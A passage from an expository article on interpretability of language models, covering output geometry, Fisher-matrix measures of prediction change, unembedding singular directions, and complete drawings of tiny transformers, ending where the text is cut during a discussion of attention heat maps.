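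The ellipsoid differs from model to model. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) collected outputs from four models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. They first mapped each model's outputs into the subspaces of the others, so that only the ellipsoid could tell the models apart. They then undid each ellipsoid's stretching, which should put that model's own outputs back on a sphere of radius 1. Outputs always landed closest to the sphere when tested against the model that had produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 model from its second-to-last training checkpoint. Real outputs lie very slightly inside the ellipsoid because normalisation layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They found this effect smaller in a model with 4,096 dimensions than in one with 64.

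### Three ways to measure a move

Suppose a final state moves from $h$ to $h + \delta$. The simplest measure of this move is its Euclidean length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the distance a ruler would give. But this length depends on coordinates that the predictions do not determine. Write $W$ for the unembedding and let $M$ be any invertible matrix. Replacing $h$ with $Mh$ and $W$ with $WM^{-1}$ leaves every logit unchanged:

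$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh$$

If $M$ stretches one axis tenfold, moves along that axis become ten times as long and no prediction changes.

Measuring the change in the logits avoids this problem. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so we first subtract the average change over the vocabulary. The squared logit distance, $D$, is the squared length of what remains.

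The change in the predicted distribution is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the probabilities go from $p_t$ to $p'_t$, it equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{p'_t}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is the natural one.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that $D$ is at least twice the KL divergence, so a sufficiently small change in the logits guarantees a small change in the prediction. The guarantee in the other direction is very weak. If every token has probability at least $\tau$, then $D$ is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Two states can therefore give nearly the same prediction with very different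 logits if the differences fall on tokens with tiny probabilities.

### The Fisher matrix

For small moves, a single matrix determines how much the prediction changes. To derive it, write the logarithm of the softmax denominator as

$$A(h) = \log\sum_t e^{w_t\cdot h + b_t}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log P(t) = w_t\cdot h + b_t - A(h)$$

Differentiating $A$ once gives the average token vector, weighted by probability:

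$$\nabla A(h) = \sum_t p_t w_t = \bar{w}$$

Differentiating again gives the Fisher matrix:

$$G(h) = \sum_t p_t\, w_t w_t^{\top} - \bar{w}\bar{w}^{\top} = W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. $G(h)$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors of tokens drawn from the model's predicted distribution.

Putting the expression for $\log P(t)$ into the definition of the KL divergence gives an exact formula, which Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, take as their starting point:

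$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+\delta}) = A(h+\delta) - A(h) - \bar{w}\cdot\delta$$

For small $\delta$, a Taylor expansion gives $A(h+\delta) \approx A(h) + \bar{w}\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\delta^{\top}G\delta$. The first two terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G(h)\,\delta = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(w_t\cdot\delta)$$

The right-hand side is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A move changes the prediction when it changes the logits of probable tokens by different amounts.

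In the four-token example, the Fisher matrix at $h = (0.5, 1)$ is

$$G \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.11 & -0.45 \\ -0.45 & 0.23 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares two steps of length 0.1 from this state, one in the direction where $G$ is largest and one in the direction where it is smallest.

| Step | Euclidean length | Squared logit distance | $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}G\delta$ | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
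| (0.097, −0.022) | 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.0111 | 0.0110 |
| (0.022, 0.097) | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

The first step's squared logit distance is about three times the second's, but its effect on the prediction is about 18 times as large. The second step mainly changes the logit of token C, whose probability is only 0.02.

When two tokens $s$ and $t$ hold nearly all the probability, in shares $q$ and $1-q$, the matrix reduces to

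$$G \approx q(1-q)\,(w_s - w_t)(w_s - w_t)^{\top}$$

When two tokens share nearly all the probability, only movement perpendicular to the boundary between their cells has a noticeable effect on the prediction. If one token has nearly all the probability, $q(1-q)$ is close to zero, where $q$ is that token's probability, and small moves in any direction have almost no effect. The Fisher matrix therefore assigns the same move different lengths in different contexts.

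*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the approximation in 11 models from six families. Picozzi made small changes, as the derivation requires, to hidden states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network, with $G$ extended to account for the remaining layers. Across 99 cases, the ratio of the measured KL divergence to the predicted one had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

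Picozzi also compared ten models on the same texts, ranking pairs of contexts by how far apart each model placed them. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between predicted distributions, 0.62 for distances between hidden states in the middle layers, and 0.61 for distances between hidden states in the last layer. Some of this gap is expected, since training pushes all models towards the same predictions but not towards the same coordinates.

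At the midpoint of a straight line between two final states, each logit is the average of its values at the two ends, so each probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its end values rather than to their average. Suppose one state gives "Paris" a probability of 0.899, "Berlin" 0.001 and "the" 0.1, and another swaps the two cities' probabilities. At the midpoint, "the" has a probability of about 0.63. A line between two cells in a drawing can therefore cross a third cell whose token is not the most likely at either end. Park and colleagues observed this pattern in a real model, where words that suited both contexts gained probability and words that suited only one lost it.

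### "Cup" or "glass"

Logit distance gives every pair of tokens the same weight, while the Fisher matrix weights pairs by how probable both tokens are. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, makes this explicit by writing both as sums over pairs. With $\Delta_t = w_t\cdot\delta$ for the change in token $t$'s logit and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary,

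$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{s<t}(\Delta_s - \Delta_t)^2, \qquad \delta^{\top}G\delta = \sum_{s<t}p_s p_t\,(\Delta_s - \Delta_t)^2$$

A vocabulary of 50,000 has about 1.25 billion pairs, nearly all of them made up of tokens that have no chance of coming next.

Xu uses the example "She poured the milk into the", after which a model might give "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising one logit by $\varepsilon$ and lowering the other by $\varepsilon$ gives $D = 2\varepsilon^2$ and $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}G\delta = \varepsilon^2/2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ these are 0.02 and 0.005, and the probability of the favoured word rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the two tokens instead have a probability of one in a million each, the same change still gives $D = 0.02$, but the effect on the prediction, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}G\delta$, is about $10^{-8}$, which is 500,000 times smaller than for "cup"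 and "glass".

### The directions that the unembedding amplifies least

Xu asked whether differences between plausible tokens tend to lie along directions that have little effect on the logits overall. The unembedding's singular values rank the directions of the final state by this overall effect. The square of each singular value measures how widely the token vectors spread along its direction, with every token counted equally. These directions also give the axes of the logit ellipsoid, and the smallest singular values correspond to the shortest axes.

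Xu folded the gains of the final normalisation into the unembedding, removed the shift common to all tokens, and sorted the singular directions from largest to smallest singular value into twenty bands, each holding 5% of the directions. The experiment covered ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

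Each model processed 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens. Xu used 512 of them to calculate an average final state and the other 1,024 for measurement. To test a band, Xu replaced the part of a document's final state in that band with the corresponding part of the average and left the rest unchanged. This removes the document's differences from the average along those directions. As controls, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as the band, then rescaled each change to the length of the band's change.

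Changes in the bottom band moved the logits by a squared distance only 0.09 to 0.29 times that of the controls. Yet in all ten models, they changed the prediction and raised the loss (the negative log probability of the actual next token) several times as much as the controls did. The bottom-band changes replaced the top token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the controls.

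The effect on the prediction, divided by the squared logit distance, varies across the spectrum. For most bands, this ratio was within about a factor of two of its value for random changes. It rose steeply over the last few bands and reached 12 to 38 times the random value in the bottom band.

The result also held for shorter contexts, computer code and instruction-tuned models. Across 56 combinations of model, text type and position, the comparison at equal length failed only for Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code. The result depended somewhat on how Xu defined the directions. The smallest Pythia model no longer showed the effect when Xu skipped folding in the gains and removing the common shift.

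Individual documents differed widely from the average. The bottom band changed the prediction more than the controls, relative to how far it moved the logits, in 83% to 93% of documents, but its total effect was larger in only 47% to 68%. The median document's loss rose about as much as under the controls, or slightly less. The tenth of documents with the largest excess over the controls accounted for most of the total excess.

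In nine of the ten models, replacing the top band raised the loss at least as much as replacing the bottom band, by 0.96 to 1.75 nats compared with 0.17 to 1.23. Replacing the top band has this effect because it moves the logits a long way. The bottom band matters far more than one would expect from its singular values, but directions with large singular values still usually have a large total effect.

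### Why the smallest directions matter

Xu traces the effect to the two most probable tokens. The final state affects their log-odds only along the difference between their token vectors, so Xu measured how much of that difference's squared length lies in each band. A random direction would have 5% in the bottom band. The difference between two tokens picked uniformly from the vocabulary has less, but the difference between the two most probable tokens has several times as much.

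Most of this is true of common tokens in general. Token pairs sampled by how often the models predict them have 7 to 11 times as large a share in the bottom band as uniformly sampled pairs. The share for the leading candidates of a particular context is only 1.3 to 1.6 times that of these common pairs. The bottom band therefore seems to hold many of the distinctions among tokens that are often plausible, with a smaller part specific to the context.

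Two further results support this explanation. The extra loss appeared only in documents where the leading pair's share in the bottom band was above 5%, and raising the softmax temperature removed the effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the bottom band changed the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as the controls. At a temperature of 8, it changed the prediction only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much, and the probabilities are so even that the KL divergence is nearly proportional to the squared logit distance.

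Xu also tried to move a prediction in a chosen direction by replacing a document's bottom-band part with that of a donor document whose top token was the recipient's second choice. In nine models, this closed a median of 15% to 54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds, beyond what random replacements of equal length did. The result for Qwen3-8B was inconclusive. Randomly chosen donors produced no such shift, but that test could show little because a random donor usually gives almost no probability to either of the recipient's top two tokens.

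All these changes push the final state to places it might never reach on ordinary text. They show what the output layer would do there, but not that the network uses the bottom band to choose between words.

### Dropping directions to compress the unembedding

A common way to compress a matrix is to discard the directions with the smallest singular values. Xu tested this on the unembedding by removing 5%, 10% or 20% of its directions without retraining. In every model and at every percentage, discarding the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than discarding random ones. At 20%, the additional loss was between 0.11 and 1.24 nats.

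Xu then ranked the same directions by their expected effect on the prediction, which requires the Fisher matrix and a set of sample documents. Removing 20% of the directions by this ranking raised the loss less than random removal did, by 0.07 to 0.28 nats. The directions removed under the two rankings overlapped by at most 27%.

A third method did better still in most models. It chose the subspace whose removal would change the logits least on actual states, taking into account how much those states vary along each direction. It had an advantage because it could remove any subspace, whereas the other two could remove only sets of singular directions. Even so, its success weakens Xu's broader argument against distance-based methods, because it minimises a distance between logits. The mistake is ranking directions by singular value alone, which ignores where the states are.

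### What a plot's axes can leave out

Xu's replacements in the bottom band changed the top token in a quarter to a half of the documents, but they would not move a point plotted along the unembedding's largest singular directions, because the singular directions are perpendicular to one another. Two states at the same point in such a plot can therefore predict different tokens, such as "cup" and "glass".

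Axes of largest variance carry a similar risk. Xu tested a subspace along the directions in which the final states vary most, with as many dimensions as a band. In most models, changes there moved the logits more than random changes did, and they altered the prediction 2.0 to 7.6 times as much. But relative to the squared logit distance, their effect was only 0.4 to 2.5 times that of random changes. Ranking directions by variance does not give the same order as ranking them by singular value. In the last layers before the output, the bottom band contains 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share of the variance. A variance-based plot may therefore include part of that band, but with only two axes out of several thousand, it can easily miss the difference between two particular tokens.

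An axis along the difference between two known candidates' token vectors can show the choice between them. Apart from any biases, the position on that axis is proportional to the log-odds of the two tokens, but it gives no information about a third candidate.

### What sorted logits show

Another way to draw the output is to ignore which token is which and plot the logits from highest to lowest. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, did this for ten models from four families on passages from ten books. They found that the logit at rank $r$ closely follows

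$$\ell_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha\log r$$

where $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately for each context. Over the top 2,000 ranks, the average $R^2$ was about 0.99 in every model. If the formula were exact, the probability at rank $r$ would be proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$.

The straight line is not evidence that a model has learned anything, because untrained Pythia models also produce it. Sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit it equally well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, and numbers from an exponential distribution reach 0.97.

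The slope changes with training. In two Pythia models, it rose from about 0.2 at the start to about 1.6 at the end, measured over the top 500 ranks. In all ten trained models, the average slope over the top 2,000 ranks was between 1.41 and 1.70. With a slope of 1.5, the top token is 2.8 times as probable as the second and 32 times as probable as the tenth. With a slope of 0.2, these ratios are 1.15 and 1.6.

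Narashiman and colleagues treat the slope as the main sign of learned structure, but it also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by five multiplies the slope by five. Their normally distributed numbers had a slope of about 0.3, so numbers five times as spread out would match a trained model's slope. Much of the increase in slope could therefore come from growth in the logits' scale. Scale cannot explain everything, because rescaling leaves $R^2$ unchanged, and $R^2$ fell at training step 64 to 0.68 in one Pythia model and 0.81 in the other before recovering.

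The fit is also less accurate at the top of the list than its $R^2$ suggests. For the smallest GPT-2, the average slope of 1.43 implies a margin of $1.43 \times \log 2 \approx 0.99$ between the two highest logits. Mabrok measured a median margin of 0.49 in the same model. The two numbers need not agree exactly, because the texts were different and the slope varies with context. But the two leading tokens are only two of the 2,000 points in the fit, so the line can get the margin between them wrong while its $R^2$ stays near 0.99.

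## Two transformers small enough to draw completely

Researchers have drawn two transformers from input to output without any projection, because the models' vectors have only two or three dimensions. The drawings show step by step how one model applies a rule it learned, but they do not show how the other finds the answers in a table it memorised.

### A model that memorised pairs of tokens

Dana built the first model during an internship at Paris Dauphine University and describes it in *visualizing small attention only transformers*. Dana wanted to find out whether attention heads can store facts, a function researchers usually attribute to feed-forward networks. The model has a vocabulary of five tokens and every input is two tokens long, so there are only 25 possible inputs. A fixed table gives the correct next token for each pair. The model is never tested on a new pair, so its accuracy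 measures how much of the table it has memorised.

The model has one layer with three heads and no feed-forward network. Hidden states, queries, keys and values all have three dimensions. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the embeddings of the two tokens and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the position vectors. The final state is

$$h = e_2 + p_2 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \mathrm{head}_k$$

The second token affects the output directly through $e_2$, but the first affects it only through the heads. If the heads added nothing, all five pairs ending in the same token would produce the same output.

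### Why the inputs form a torus

Dana applied LayerNorm to the token embeddings before adding the position vectors, whereas most transformers normalise the hidden state just before the heads. In three dimensions this puts every token on a circle or an ellipse, so one angle describes a token and two angles, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, describe a pair of tokens.

Both angles return to their starting point after 360 degrees, so pairs of them form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. One angle gives the position around the ring, and the other the position around the tube. Cutting the torus open and unrolling it gives a square with $\theta_1$ along one side and $\theta_2$ along the other. A path that leaves the square on the right re-enters on the left, and one that leaves at the top re-enters at the bottom.

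This method works only for very small models. In four dimensions, LayerNorm would put the tokens on an ordinary sphere, so each token would need two numbers and each pair would need four. In three dimensions, a third input token would add a third angle.

Dana's main picture colours each point of the square by the token the model would predict there, with a stronger colour for a higher probability. Twenty-five dots mark the actual inputs, each in the colour of its correct answer, so a dot that matches its background is a pair the model has memorised. The dots form a grid because the model uses the same five embeddings at both positions.

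The borders between the colours are intricate, which Dana attributes mainly to the flexibility of the attention weights. But only the 25 dots correspond to real inputs. Training never penalised the model for its predictions between them, so much of the detail in the borders may be accidental.

### How the QK circuit sets the edges

Each head compares the query at the second position with the keys at both positions. With only two keys, the softmax reduces to a function of one number, the second token's score minus the first token's score. Dana's formula, which leaves out the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, gives the weight on the first token as

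$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{r}}, \qquad r = (e_2+p_2)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\,\big[(e_2+p_2)-(e_1+p_1)\big]$$

Every entry of $e_1$ is a combination of $\cos\theta_1$ and $\sin\theta_1$, and likewise for $e_2$ and $\theta_2$. Multiplying out therefore turns $r$ into a sum of waves on the torus, with a constant and a cosine and sine of each of five angles, $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$, $2\theta_2$, $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $\theta_1-\theta_2$. The doubled angle appears because the second token supplies both the query and one of the keys. That makes 11 terms, but $W_{QK}$ has only nine entries, so two of the coefficients depend on the others.

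The weight on the first token is one half wherever $r = 0$. These points form curves that separate the part of the torus where the head attends mostly to the first token from the part where it attends mostly to the second. Even with only nine coefficients, the curves can take so many shapes that Dana found no simple description of them.

Heads with one-dimensional queries and keys are easier to analyse. They have seven terms and five free coefficients, and $r$ factorises into

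$$r = q_2\,(k_2 - k_1)$$

where $q_2$ is the query and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the keys. The edge then consists of the points where the query is zero and the points where the two keys are equal. The query depends only on the second token, so it is zero along at most two straight lines across the square. With three-dimensional heads, $r$ is a sum of three such products and no longer splits up this way.

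To show the effect of these edges, Dana replaced the softmax with a rule that puts all the weight on the higher-scoring token. Each head then copies one of the two tokens. On one side of an edge, its output changes only with $\theta_1$, and on the other side only with $\theta_2$. The OV circuit applies the same linear map on both sides, so it changes the vectors the head writes but does not move the edge. Putting the softmax back blurs the edge.

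Dana drew the head outputs by using their three coordinates as amounts of red, green and blue, so that adding two pictures would show the sum of two heads. This works only where every coordinate is within the range a screen can display. The edges of each head remain visible in the sum of all three. If attention were all-or-nothing, these edges would divide the torus into regions of up to eight types, one for each way the three heads can each attend to one of two tokens.

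### From the torus to the cells

The unembedding has no biases, so its cells are cones. Dana so rescaled the final states to length one and drew the cells as patches on a sphere. Black dots show where the 25 input pairs end up after the attention layer, and white dots show the directions of the five token vectors. The black dots no longer form a grid. The model has memorised a pair if its black dot lies in the patch of the correct token. A white dot can lie outside its own token's patch, because a token with a longer vector may have a higher logit there.

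Another drawing shows the attention layer's output in three-dimensional space, where it traces out a bent and stretched torus as the two angles vary. The cones of the unembedding divide the surface of possible final states into regions, and unrolling that surface with its colours would reproduce the square map of predictions.

The drawings now show every part of the model, but they do not explain its predictions. Dana found that neither the edges nor the colours of the heads correspond in any obvious way to the borders in the prediction map. One reason is that a prediction changes only where the final state crosses from one cone into another. This can happen far from any edge because the embeddings change smoothly with the angles. Crossing an edge may also leave the final state in the same cone.

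### Whether the heads share the work

The three heads do not divide the table's 25 pairs among themselves, although Dana had suspected they might. If they did, each head alone would get a different set of pairs right, and the three accuracies would add up to one. The prediction maps Dana drew for each head alone did not show this pattern.

The result does not rule out cooperation between heads, because no head was trained to predict alone. The model adds the head outputs before choosing a token, and the sum can fall in a cell that contains none of the individual outputs. Suppose the token vectors are $A = (3, 0)$, $B = (0, 1)$ and $C = (-1, -1)$, as in the earlier example. A head that writes $(1, 2)$ would predict A on its own, and one that writes $(-2, 0.5)$ would predict C. Their sum is $(-1, 2.5)$, which predicts B. If B is the correct answer, each head would fail the test alone, even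 though the model needs both to predict B.

In a second test, Dana mixed the heads using non-negative weights $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ that summed to one, and plotted each mixture's accuracy on a triangle. Each corner represents a single head, and the centre represents equal weights. Every head has a weight of one in the trained model, so equal weights of one third match it only if the direct term $e_2 + p_2$ is also reduced to a third, or if the weights are tripled.

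Over the whole table, accuracy was highest at the centre. Dana then drew separate triangles for single inputs and for all inputs with the same correct answer. These varied with the random seed that set the model's starting weights. In some, accuracy was highest at one corner, which suggests that one head was mostly responsible for those inputs. In others, accuracy was high at two corners, and Dana concluded that the third head was useless for those inputs. Sometimes the best mixtures lay between two corners, so two heads seemed to store the answers together, and sometimes there was no pattern. Dana considered the results inconclusive without a clearer measure of what it means to understand the mechanism.

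In the third experiment, Dana tried to force the heads to divide the table among themselves. Dana trained one head alone, froze it, trained a second head to improve on the result, and then did the same with a third. The model learned less of the table this way than when all three heads trained together. Dana concluded that dividing the table among heads is not optimal, and that ordinary training therefore does not produce such a division.

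The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. Dana trained the first head on the whole table, froze it before adding the others, and gave the later heads less training time. The experiment shows that this way of adding heads works badly, but three heads trained together could still each handle a share of the pairs.

Dana also suggested that the model was too small for the heads to work separately. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2024) proves that one attention layer with $H$ heads can memorise at least $Hd_h + d$ answers. With three heads and three dimensions throughout, that is at least 12 of the 25 pairs. This is only a rough estimate of the model's capacity, as the proof covers a model without normalisation. In the paper's experiments, with 50 tokens and 2,500 pairs, accuracy rose much faster with the number of heads than the formula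 guarantees.

Dana found no definite algorithm and offered two possible explanations. The table may have no structure to find, or the best weights for the task may be inherently "messy". Even with enough heads for each to handle its own pairs, Dana saw no reason for training to produce that arrangement by default, and proposed adding a penalty that favors understandable solutions.

### A model that repeats the last even number

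The tokens in Mahajne and Moldwin's model are the numbers from 0 to 10 and the sign +. After a +, the next token must be the most recent even number, so 5 3 8 7 + continues with 8. Any token may follow a number.

The training data consisted of 2,000 sequences of 20 to 50 tokens. Except after a +, each new token had a 30% chance of being + and was otherwise a random number. The model trained for 20,000 steps on batches of eight, which took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. It processes at most eight tokens at a time.

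The ordinary training loss is a poor measure of whether such a model has learned the rule, because most tokens in these sequences are random and even a perfect model would have an average loss of about 2.3 nats on them. Mahajne and Moldwin therefore tracked the rule error, the share of positions after a + where the model's top prediction is wrong. It began at about 90%, roughly the level of guessing among 12 tokens, and ended near zero. It barely moved for the first 7,500 steps, although the loss was already falling. During those steps the model learned how common each token is and how to distinguish + from the numbers.

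### From embeddings to attention weights

The trained token embeddings fall into three groups. The even numbers are spread out at the top of the plane, the odd numbers cluster in the middle, and + is far from both. This suits the task, which requires the model to distinguish the even numbers from one another but not the odd ones.

The position vectors form a ladder, with position 0 at the bottom and position 7 at the top. Adding them to the token embeddings turns each token into a column of eight points. The ladder is small compared with the distances between the three groups, so they remain separate.

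The query for a + has to score highest with the key of the last even number. The queries for + lie close together, well away from the queries for numbers. They score higher with the keys of even numbers than with those of odd numbers, and higher with later keys than with earlier ones.

These two preferences could conflict, for example when an odd number comes after the last even one. Because the model adds token and position vectors and has no normalisation, the score splits into two parts:

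$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot W_K x_j}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{q_i \cdot W_K p_j}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the token embedding at position $j$ and $p_j$ is the position vector. For the last even number to score highest in every sequence, the advantage of even numbers over all other tokens must be larger than the most a later position can add. Moving one position later must also add more than the difference between the scores of any two even numbers. The even numbers must therefore differ mainly in a direction that has little effect on the score. Two dimensions are enough for this, with one direction for choosing which token to attend to and another for recording which even number it is.

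### Following one sequence to its answer

Mahajne and Moldwin trace the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + through the whole network. The rule requires 6 as the next token.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 4 | 1 | + | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 | + |
| Most likely next token | + | + | 4 | + | + | + | + | 6 |

The embedding step selects eight of the 96 possible points, one for each position. The + at position 7 can attend to all eight positions, including its own. Its query has the largest dot product with the key of the 6 at position 4, which is the most recent even number, since the 9 and the 5 after it are odd. After the softmax, most of the attention goes to the 6. The + at position 2 cannot attend to later positions, so the only even number available to it is the 4 at position 0, even though the later 4 and 6 also have suitable keys.

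The head then averages the value vectors with these weights. For the final +, the result is almost a copy of the value vector of the 6. Adding it to the embedding of + gives a new point,

$$z_7 = e_7 + \sum_{j \le 7} a_{7j}\,v_j$$

where $e_7$ is the sum of the token embedding and position vector at position 7.

Mahajne and Moldwin's coloured map of the plane shows which token the rest of the network predicts from each point. In the upper half, no number stands out and + is the most likely token, which matches its frequency in the training data. The lower half has a separate zone for each even number, where that number has nearly all the probability.

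Every + is already in the lower half before attention. Its embedding alone indicates that an even number comes next, but not which one. The attention output moves the + at position 7 into the zone for 6, and the + at position 2 into the zone for 4. The numbers in the sequence end up in the upper half, where the model predicts a + or a random number.

Mahajne and Moldwin also plotted all the value vectors on this map and found them in the same order as the zones for the even numbers. This matching order helps explain how different even numbers move a + towards different zones, although the output layers never receive a value vector alone. The model always adds the attention output to an embedding first.

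### Boundaries before the feed-forward network

This map shows the points $z$ that enter the feed-forward network, whereas the output partition divides the space of final states $h = z + F(z)$. A boundary on the map consists of all the points $z$ whose final states lie on a straight boundary in that space.

Each of the 32 neurons uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. These 32 lines divide the plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece, $h$ is a linear function of $z$ plus a constant, so the boundaries between predictions on the map are straight, but they can bend where two pieces meet. The zones need not be convex, and a token could have several separate zones.

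### Why only one of the pictures reads as an algorithm

| | Dana | Mahajne and Moldwin |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Memorise a table of answers | Repeat the last even number after + |
| Possible full inputs | 25 | About 430 million |
| Dimensions | 3 | 2 |
| Heads | 3 | 1 |
| Feed-forward neurons | None | 32 |

Dana's drawings are more complete in that they show the answer for every possible input at once. The 96 input vectors of Mahajne and Moldwin's model combine into $12^8$ sequences of eight tokens, too many to draw. But only Mahajne and Moldwin's drawings explain something, because a reader who knows how the query for + ranks the 96 keys can predict which token it will attend to most in any sequence.

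The difference in task is the most obvious explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that pure memorisation leaves nothing meaningful to find in a network's intermediate steps. A useful intermediate feature, such as whether a number is even, would have to be shared by many inputs and help determine the answer. But such a feature would also help the model guess answers it had never seen, so the task would no longer be pure memorisation. A purely memorised task can therefore be fully explained only by the table of inputs and answers. The team developed this argument after failing to explain how five feed-forward layers of Pythia 2.8B, with about 50,000 neurons, recall the sports of 1,500 athletes.

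The argument fits Dana's result well, but memorised facts can leave a visible pattern. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained transformers to memorise which points of a network follow which, and all the models were more than 99.9% accurate. For small-world networks, which have mostly local links and a few long-range ones, distances between the model's vectors partly matched distances in the network (rank correlation 0.63). For simple chains the correlation was only 0.04, although chains have an obvious order. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports a stronger tendency towards geometric arrangements, even when storing each fact separately would be just as compact and easier to learn. Researchers therefore cannot yet tell from the task alone whether a memorised table will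 produce a readable picture.

Even when a task follows a rule, the picture can be hard to read. Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) also drew a two-dimensional transformer completely in *A Visual Case Study of the Training Dynamics in Neural Networks*. Its task was to say whether the sum of the first five of 12 numbers, each 0 or 1, was odd or even. The neatest solution ignores the last seven numbers and sorts the inputs into six clusters, one for each possible sum. Some trained models came close to this. Others attended to irrelevant numbers and relied on the value matrix to cancel the error, or split the inputs into more clusters than necessary. A few grouped the inputs in no recognisable way but still gave correct answers on new examples.

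The two models also differ in their number of heads. With one head, the head's output is the whole contribution of attention, so Mahajne and Moldwin could follow it directly to a zone on the map. With three heads, only the sum of their outputs matters. But models with several heads can still be easy to interpret. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models to read two names followed by a repetition of one of them, and to predict the name that was not repeated. A model with one head gave each name a probability of about one half, while a model with two heads always predicted the correct name.

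Adhikari found that one head writes roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the other writes roughly the correct name's direction minus the wrong one's. Adding these cancels the wrong name and reinforces the correct one. The second head also writes some of the sum. Each head does part of the calculation for every input. Dana tested mainly for heads that specialise in certain inputs, and could easily have missed this division of the calculation.

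Mahajne and Moldwin's picture also looks simpler because it leaves the 32 feed-forward neurons unexplained. They claim near-complete interpretability only for the embeddings and attention. Dana's model has no feed-forward network, so its attention heads must separate the pairs on their own, and the drawings show the entire process.

These comparisons make the task the most likely explanation, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure. Training Dana's three-headed model on a table with a simple rule, such as addition modulo five, would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the architecture.

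### One run, one layer

Mahajne and Moldwin analysed a single trained model, so nobody knows whether another run would produce the same groups. Odonnat and colleagues found that the final solution depended strongly on the random starting weights. The final attention patterns resembled the initial ones, and changing the learning rate or batch size made little difference if the starting weights stayed the same. Dana's triangles also changed from seed to seed. A drawing of one model can therefore show exactly how that model works without showing how models usually solve the task.

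Adding a second layer would make even a two-dimensional model much harder to draw. In the first layer, the input at each position depends only on the token and the position, which gives 96 points. In the second, it also depends on the information the first layer's head brings in from earlier positions, so the same 12 tokens and eight positions could produce up to 469 million points. These would still lie in a plane and need no projection, but there would be too many to label or to check the pattern by eye.

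## Drawing why a head attends to one token and not another

In Mahajne and Moldwin's model, a single two-dimensional plot of queries and keys is enough to predict where each + will attend. Queries and keys in the smallest GPT-2 have 64 dimensions, too many to plot this way. Most pictures of attention in larger models start from the attention weights instead, which are easy to draw but don't show why one token received more weight than another.

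### Heat maps and line diagrams

An attention heat map is a grid with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. Darker cells mark larger weights. In a language model that reads from left to right, nearly half the grid is empty because no position can attend to a later one. A head that attends to the previous token produces a stripe just below the diagonal, and one that always attends to the first token produces a dark first column.

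The other common design shows the text twice, in two columns, and joins the tokens with lines that are stronger where the weights are larger. The interactive tool BertViz (2019) used such lines, while exBERT (2020) used heat maps. *AttentionViz* notes that each picture in these early tools covers only one text, so a researcher who sees a pattern has to check other texts one by one to see whether it holds.

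### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A dark cell is not necessarily the reason for a model's prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention explains predictions in text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its main models were BiLSTMs rather than transformers. A BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. In these models, a single attention step then averages the resulting hidden states.

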